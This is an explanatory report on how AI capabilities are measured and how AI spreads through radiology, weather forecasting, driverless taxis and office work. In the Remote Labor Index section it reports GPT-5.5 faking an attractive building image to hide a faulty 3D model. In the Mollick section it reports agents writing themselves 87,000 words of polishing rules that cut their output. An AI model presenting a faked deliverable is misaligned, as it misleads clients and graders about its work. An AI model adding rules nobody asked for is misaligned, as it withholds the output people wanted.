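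A more basic objection is that most of METR's original tasks have results that software can check, and companies can use such checks as rewards in reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update therefore includes some work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

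Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research work than the chart suggests. He also finds that the length of task models could complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart predict. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff choose what to give the models and may hand over messier jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the measured length. Even so, workplace data are better evidence of what models can do at work than an extrapolation is.

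### Work that someone would pay for

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing plan. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9% that December and GPT-5.4 in 83% in March 2026. The company has since moved to an internal version with longer assignments, GDPval v2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. Without the scores themselves, the gain doesn't show how close either model comes to a professional.

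Results on the Remote Labor Index are far lower. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the index from 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

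Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it. Its score corresponds to 35 successes, so it would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the projects it did not attempt. Its lead is also less convincing because it had a larger budget. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, notes in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project because its tokens are more expensive, while the other models had $50. The researchers had also improved the harness since the first tests by adding a second agent that played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction, so not all of the rise since October 2025 comes from better models.

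METR's curve doesn't seem to apply to these projects. If it did, a model with a 40-hour horizon and β = 1 would complete 78% of those that take 11.5 hours, and a success rate of 16% at that length would imply a horizon of only about two hours. 新智元 reports that, across the index's many fields, the time a project takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. A drawing that a designer can make quickly can be harder for a model than a long program. "A week of human work" therefore describes what a model can do on the kinds of work in METR's collection.

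The projects are also hard to grade automatically. AI judges ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people gave it. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was faulty. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which current systems do badly.

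Epoch ran a smaller test on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index. None reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A report with one serious error may have to be redone, so a model that meets two-thirds of the criteria may do less than two-thirds of the job.

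Scores are much higher on GDPval than on the other two tests partly because its tasks usually require one document and include the background information. A freelance project can require several kinds of file that have to fit together, and in Epoch's tasks the model has to find the background information itself.

### Jagged intelligence

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the term "jagged intelligence" for models that solve very hard problems and fail at very easy ones. At the time, a chatbot could solve a difficult mathematics problem and then answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In early 2026 a question circulated about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some chatbots recommended walking because the distance was short, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

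People's abilities are also uneven, but in familiar ways. A person who can write a proof can be trusted to compare two decimals, so a hard exam is a fair guide to how people will do on easier work, but a much worse guide to how a language model will. Training adds to the unevenness because reinforcement learning improves mathematics and code, where software can check the answer, far more easily than it improves a model's ability to choose a research question.

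Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, applied the idea to AGI. In an April 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he called o3 and Gemini 2.5 a possible "Jagged AGI", superhuman at some tasks but so unreliable at others that it took human expertise to know which were which. He used the term again in November 2026 for Anthropic's newest model, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in One Useful Thing. His test for AGI is whether a system is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. Even with these exclusions, his answer to whether the model met the test was "almost".

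Mollick tested Fable 5.2 on tasks from several fields. Given a single instruction, it turned a small USB keyboard with lights into a games console and wrote six games for it, although he knew of no published instructions for this. It also designed a business that tells equipment sellers about planned parks and waterworks, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

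The faults he found were mostly failures of taste and judgment rather than simple errors. When he asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first attempt was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but had noticed none of them on its own. It also wrote a study of how company registration fees affect the number of new firms. The idea made the study better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

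Another experiment went wrong in a similar way, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). Fable 5.2 and a group of subordinate agents built 328 virtual worlds in two days. Mollick then told them to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones. Output fell from hundreds a day to about ten, and he found that the agents had written themselves 87,000 words of rules for polishing.

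These are one user's impressions, made without a blind comparison, and he admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether the model failed or his instruction was vague. But they agree with METR's finding on judgment and Epoch's on office work. If the gaps have moved from arithmetic to knowing when to stop, they will be harder to measure, because there is no answer key for judgments such as whether a paper should have been 40 pages long.

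### Claims that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has claimed that the era of AGI has begun. Under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, GDPval gives the claim some support, but the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's office tasks count against it. The freelance results are from July and don't include Astra, which could score much higher. Astra would need more than three times Fable 5's score to complete even half of the projects, and the test includes only projects that people can do remotely.

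ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking result, declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It had already said when it launched version 3 of the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard in response to Astra's result. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do. ARC Prize still considers Astra a major step and its result meaningful progress towards generalisation.

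Marcus also disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI. ARC's games test only some of the ten abilities in the definition of AGI that he co-wrote. The Next Web objected that the 99.9% score came from the harness, not the model. This is only partly right, because Astra had to work out the games' rules itself and no harness could have supplied them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks. He was not surprised that models fall short on them and thinks researchers need to do much more of this work.

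ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI systems that improve themselves. Designers of such tests can't set the right answers in advance, so they will face the same difficulty as METR's staff, who had to read every proposal and judge whether it was useful.

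## How specialised systems entered medicine, weather forecasting and driving

A system can score very well in tests for years before anyone relies on it at work. The delay was about three years in weather forecasting, and driverless taxis took thirteen years to reach the public. Hospitals can now choose from over a thousand AI tools for radiology, but they still employ radiologists to read the scans.

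### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. The argument seemed sound at the time because reading a scan looks much like labelling a photograph.

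Ten years later, radiologists are doing well. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. The Mayo Clinic may not be typical, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the average American radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000, which is consistent with continued demand. Still, The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

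Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. One Mayo radiologist already uses a tool she helped develop, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

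The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI devices in its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. The FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses some devices. By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices, of which 1,104 (76%) were for radiology.

FDA authorisation allows companies to sell these devices, but any one of them could be in hundreds of hospitals or in none. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of the radiologists who replied used AI in their practice. The FDA has authorised most of the devices since then, so the share is probably higher now.

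There are so many devices partly because they are specialised, and a hospital usually has to buy, install and check a separate tool for each job. In 2025, 221 manufacturers received 295 authorisations, so a hospital that wants ten new tools may have to deal with nearly ten suppliers.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening suits specialised networks well because radiologists look for one disease in a standard kind of picture, and most pictures are normal. In January 2020, Google Health researchers reported that a network made fewer errors than radiologists on old mammograms from Britain and the United States. Researchers in Sweden ran a randomised trial called MASAI to find out what happens when radiologists use such a network in their daily work, which old mammograms can't show.

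Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual there. In the other group, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

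The rule determines most of the reduction in work. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, so 1,000 women needed roughly 900 + 2 × 100 = 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a reduction of 45%. The researchers measured a reduction of 44.2%.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and some were missed by the radiologists at screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give the final figures in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the number of cancers found at screening.

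| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivity follows from the two rows above it. With AI support it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

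The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although there were 82 with AI support and 93 without, a 12% fall that many headlines repeated. It was designed to show that AI support is not much worse, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed because the upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference.

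The increase in cancers found at screening is better established, but its benefit is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next round. Early treatment probably helps some of these women, but other cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm. An expert panel takes a more hopeful view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Counting deaths would settle the question but take much longer.

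Results from ordinary screening programmes were similar, although they don't come from randomised comparisons. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Denmark's programme introduced AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and readers' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

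How much work AI saves depends on how a country organises breast screening. In Korea, a single radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI has no second reading to replace. AI support there raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, but that benefit has to justify an added cost. Sweden and Germany normally use two readers and have too few radiologists, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI.

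Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says adoption is easy in practice because a region basically has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Gathering the evidence took much longer, with almost five years between the first participant's enrolment and the published result on interval cancers.

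### Weather forecasts from 2022 to 2026

Neural networks first produced competitive global weather forecasts in 2022. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), such models began to match or beat physics-based ones over the following years. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, ran several of them daily, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet, and published their scores beside those of its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It also built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

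The AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, meaning ECMWF supports it around the clock and national weather services can build on it. This version made one forecast at a time. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 forecasts. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% for some, including surface temperature. It runs more than ten times faster than they do and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Part of the reason is its coarser grid, which has points 31 km apart instead of 9 km and so needs only about a twelfth as many to cover the same area.

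In May 2026 a second version of the AIFS added forecasts of waves and snow cover. By ECMWF's own account (2026), the new version's single forecast was better than the physics-based model at predicting snow cover and, at least in the medium range, waves. ECMWF stopped running the outside networks in real time on the day it introduced this version.

ECMWF kept running the IFS, which received a major upgrade the same day, with better handling of sudden heavy rain and a new model of oceans and sea ice. The IFS gives more local detail and covers parts of the Earth system that the AIFS doesn't. The AIFS also can't start a forecast without the IFS, because its input is an estimate of the present atmosphere that ECMWF makes from a short physics-based forecast and about 60 million observations. The AIFS was trained on past estimates of this kind, so errors in the physics-based system can enter through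 both its training and its starting point.

The AIFS has replaced one step of forecasting for some purposes. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes how researchers at ECMWF are trying to end the AIFS's dependence on the IFS with networks that predict the weather directly from observations. ECMWF is still planning further versions of the IFS, including one for its next supercomputer (Sleigh, 2026, *Model cycle updates*).

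### Driverless taxis

In 2007 six driverless cars completed a course through a mock city in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google started its own project two years later, and in October 2020 its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's software, the Waymo Driver, relies heavily on neural networks, and the whole system is specialised because it only drives.

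Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before, and by the end of October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Some news reports count 13 operating areas. In May 2026 the company reported 500,000 rides a week and was aiming for a million a week by the end of the year.

*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the more detailed figures that California publishes. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. But the cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove from July to September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo's remote staff also helped stopped cars 161,824 times in those three months, about four times per 100 rides.

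The service still loses money. Waymo belongs to a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million between July and September. The division also contains other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's.

Waymo doesn't train a separate system for each city, as DeepMind did for each Atari game. It adapts one system, and its published accounts describe roughly this procedure:

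1. A small fleet arrives, and people drive the cars manually while they map the streets and record local conditions.
2. The cars drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel, who reports anything unusual about the place.
3. Engineers compare the driving with an established baseline, and retrain or adjust the software where local conditions require it.
4. The cars carry employees without a driver, and then members of the public, once Waymo's safety checks are complete and regulators have given any approval they require.

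Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) claims that each new city needs fewer local adjustments. Outsiders can't check this directly, but the pace of expansion is consistent with it. In early July 2026 Waymo was preparing to remove the specialists from its cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and by 2 September it was opening its service to the public in all three cities.

### Floods and closed freeways

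Handling rare situations has been harder than expanding to new cities. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas. The car had detected the water and slowed down but did not stop, according to the safety regulator's account in Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. So the sensors had worked, and the mistake was in deciding how to respond. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. Until it had a permanent fix, it kept its cars away from fast roads when there was a higher risk of flooding, because it couldn't yet rely on the software in those conditions.

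Freeway construction zones have caused more lasting trouble. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that, from early April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into closed zones in California and Arizona more than a dozen times. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, updated their software and returned to the freeways at the end of July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another closed zone. The next day, one tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market.

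Waymo said in May that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, a dozen failures in the seven weeks before the May suspension would be about one in 40,000. This average understates the problem, because most of those zones were presumably ordinary roadworks with an open lane. Fully closed freeways are much rarer, so the cars could fail often on them without much effect on the average.

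Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same roads, and neither freeway incident in November caused a collision. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, agrees that the cars are safer than human drivers. But he told a local television station that they can identify everything on the road and still often fail to understand the context (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). A person knows not to overtake a row of police cars across a freeway, even without having seen one before.

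### Why the delays differ

| Use | Early strong result | Arrival in routine use | Years between | What still works beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Google Health's comparison, 2020 | Many Swedish regions, by 2026 (some sites elsewhere started earlier) | Up to 6 | At least one radiologist per mammogram |
| Global weather forecasts | First competitive networks, 2022 | ECMWF's AIFS, 2025 | 3 | The physics-based IFS |
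| Driverless taxis | DARPA's contest, 2007 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 | 13 | Remote staff |

The cars of 2007 started much further from a usable product than the weather networks of 2022 did, because they relied mostly on hand-written software and drove on closed roads.

The time validation takes explains a large part of the differences. ECMWF routinely compares ten-day forecasts with the weather ten days later, over the whole globe. MASAI's researchers had to wait about two years for each woman's next screening. Fatal road accidents are so rare that measuring their rate takes even longer. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, since the chance of seeing no deaths when three are expected is e⁻³, or 5%. Waymo had driven about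 170 million miles by May 2026. Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner.

The number of sites where a system needs testing also matters. ECMWF's network forecasts the same global atmosphere it was trained on, so one evaluation serves all ECMWF members. But networks that read chest X-rays often did worse on patients from hospitals that weren't in their training data, so each hospital should test a new tool on its own scans, even if many others have already tested it on theirs.

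Integration is easy when the new system fits into an existing process. The AIFS receives the same starting data as the IFS, and forecasters can compare the two or ignore the new one. In breast screening, the software replaces a second reading that was already routine. Waymo, by contrast, had to build a taxi company, with vehicles, depots and remote staff. Freeway access also affects its business, because passengers want to get to airports.

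In radiology, liability and payment mainly slow the adoption of AI. A radiologist signs the report and can be sued over a missed cancer whether or not software was involved, so radiologists have little reason to skip looking at the scan. American insurers seldom pay extra for a scan read with software, so a hospital has to recover the software's cost through time saved. A public programme that pays for both the radiologists and the software, as in Sweden, keeps the saving. A driverless car has no driver to share the blame, so Waymo has a strong incentive to withdraw a service quickly after a failure.

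Brittleness explains little about why radiologists still have jobs. In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study in Sweden, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 0.98). Even if it did so at every hospital, it would cover only one of the many kinds of examination that radiologists interpret, and they also advise other doctors and perform procedures. Individual tools have spread slowly more because of the need for evidence, payment and installation work than because of brittleness. But brittleness accounts for some of that need, because hospitals have to repeat checks when a good result at one doesn't guarantee a good result at the next.

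Institutions did little to delay the adoption of deep learning in weather forecasting. The physics-based model remains in use mostly for technical reasons, including its finer grid and the starting conditions it supplies. Networks also tend to underestimate extremes unlike any in their training data.

For driverless cars, brittleness is the main cause. California regulators banned Waymo from freeways three months after approving a large expansion of its service area in August 2026, so they weren't simply opposed to the technology. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem its June recall was supposed to correct.

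## How fast general-purpose models are spreading through work

Whether general-purpose models are spreading through work faster than specialised ones depends on what researchers count. They ought to spread much faster, because an office worker can try one chatbot on ten jobs in an afternoon, while a radiology department buys a separate tool for each job. The number of people who use a chatbot has grown very quickly, but the number of firms that use AI has grown more slowly. AI still affects only a small share of most people's working time, and its effect on firms' output and earnings is smaller still.

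### People who use a chatbot

OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, CTV News reports. It had counted 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in late February and just over 50 million subscribers at about the same time, so roughly one user in 18 was paying. User counts don't show how many people use ChatGPT at work, or what for.

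According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 said they used generative AI (models that produce text, pictures or code), for work or privately. Nearly 90% of these users used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day, or about 15% of everyone surveyed.

The Real-Time Population Survey, a large online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, has asked about generative AI use at work since 2024. In August of that year, 28% of workers used it in their jobs (Harvard Gazette, 2024). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% did by November 2025. The Stanford lab finds that this survey and Gallup's both show work use rising towards 50%, while a third survey shows a fall. Differences in question wording may explain some of the disagreement. Pew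 Research Center (2026) changed its question about chatbots this year, which it had previously asked only of people who had heard of them.

### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers once in twelve weeks, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In early November 2025, 17.3% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. By the end of July 2026 the share was 22%, according to Tran (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October. The July figure is safer because the Bureau may have reworded its question again in the autumn, and Kent Applied's chart starts a separate line for a change of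 wording.

An older Census series can't be joined to this one because the question changed. Until the autumn of 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its adverts would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The Economic Innovation Group reports that, on the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Joining the two series would show a jump of seven points in two months, more than in the previous twenty months combined, but almost all of it could come from the new wording. Multiplying the old figures by a fixed number wouldn't correct for this, since the share of firms that use AI only for office work can change over time.

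The old question also led to a premature, and perhaps false, alarm about weak demand. In November 2025 The Economist used answers to that question to estimate that the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had slipped to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The share of firms reporting AI use on the broader question then rose by almost five percentage points in under nine months.

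Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI rather well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate in June matched this (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, reports that firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, which it did. In July they expected it to rise another three percentage points by early 2027. If the October figure is comparable, most of that rise happened in two months.

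Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Willison's averages of recent surveys put AI use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in AI use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, which make up most American firms.

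Larger firms are more likely to use AI, which helps to explain how 41% of workers could use generative AI in late 2025 when only 18% of firms did. If one firm with 110 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't, then 10% of firms use AI but 55% of employees work at one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted firms by employment, which raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%. That is still below 41%, and the true gap is wider because not everyone at a firm that uses AI uses it personally. Some workers probably use chatbots that their managers don't know about or don't think to report.

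Other surveys give far higher figures for firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census with payment data from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, and with McKinsey's yearly survey, which *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) covers a survey of 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses.

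| Firms covered | What counts as use | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employers of all sizes (Census) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| The same, weighted by employment | The same | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 |
| American businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% | September 2026 |
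| Firms of executives in four countries | Active use of AI | 69% | Published 2026 |
| Small businesses from Goldman Sachs's programme | Any use of AI | 86% | August 2026 |
| Employers of McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% | May–June 2026 |

These figures cover different groups, so they don't conflict. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and a business owner who signs up for a training programme is probably keener on new methods than most. The Census figures are the best of the six for measuring how far AI has spread through an economy, but their definition of "AI" includes older techniques such as speech recognition, so some of the firms counted may not use a general-purpose model.

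Adoption in Europe looks broadly similar. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The share ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and asks about a list of technologies, so its 20% isn't directly comparable with the American 18% for the same year. In the survey of executives, the share of firms using AI ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, according to the American Action Forum.

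### The share of tasks and hours

A firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for a slogan or the whole accounts department relies on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that 57% of American firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Tran cites a Census survey from February in which about half of the firms using AI didn't appear to use it for any of the tasks listed. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 15% of the small businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

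Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured this task by task. They added questions to four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, with almost 14,000 workers in all. Each worker named an occupation and saw the ten most important tasks that an official US database lists for it. The worker ticked the tasks that were part of the job, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The adoption rate of a task is therefore

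users of generative AI for the task / workers who do the task

Bick and colleagues call the use of generative AI at work "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. For individual tasks, the share of workers using it exceeded 20% in two out of five tasks and 70% in none. Use was highest in data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest in manual work and personal services. Even where use was common, many workers in the same job did the same task without AI.

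AI companies measure which tasks people use AI for by sorting their users' conversations. The best-known example is the Anthropic Economic Index. For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its Claude models by what they produced, and found that 17% ended in an explanation, 15% in a document or report, and 11% in personal guidance. About 35% of weekday conversations were for private use, as were almost half of those at weekends. Surveys can't match this detail, because few people remember what they asked a chatbot days earlier.

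But such data are a poor measure of how much of a country's work AI does. They cover only one company's users, and software has to guess the task from the text, usually without knowing the user's job. If an accountant asks a chatbot to improve the wording of an audit report, the software labels the task as editing, while the official database would list it under preparing reports. Bick and colleagues found that over 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were labelled "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. When they compared their own survey with data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

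Anthropic's own survey of about 9,700 Claude users shows the same problem. Managers made up 23% of those who answered, yet only 4% of sessions looked like management tasks, so managers evidently use Claude for other things. (Anthropic doesn't claim that the survey is representative. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, against 4% of American employees.)

A task's share of sessions can also differ from its share of working time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their time. As models take on longer jobs, the number of exchanges can fall while the amount of work rises. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in Claude's chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers,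 where the model can keep working by itself.

There is little direct evidence of how many hours people spend using AI at work. In the four-country survey, more than two-thirds of executives regularly used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

### More code, slightly more software

Programmers have adopted general-purpose models more thoroughly than almost anyone, and their work leaves detailed records. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. To measure how much more software this produces, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because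 many who appeared not to have adopted a tool that year could have been using AI privately.

The study covers three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. These are the cumulative effects of adopting all three.

| Stage of the work | Amount after adoption, compared with before |
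|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The increase of 180% in commits had shrunk to 30% by the time a version was ready for users. Demirer and colleagues put this down to the human work that follows the writing, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, C, with human effort, H. If both start at 1 and count equally (an assumption made here to keep the example short), the result is

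output = (½ · C⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. Raising code (C) to 2.8 while human review (H) stays at 1 increases output by 24%, and even an unlimited supply of code would increase it by only 26%. If people could also review 2.8 times as much, output would also be 2.8 times as high.

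The study isn't a randomised experiment, so its results may partly reflect developers adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers guarded against this by matching developers on twelve weeks of earlier activity and by running the same analysis on tools without AI. They had no direct measure of quality and couldn't see software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie. They also cite a randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower, although the tools it tested are now old.

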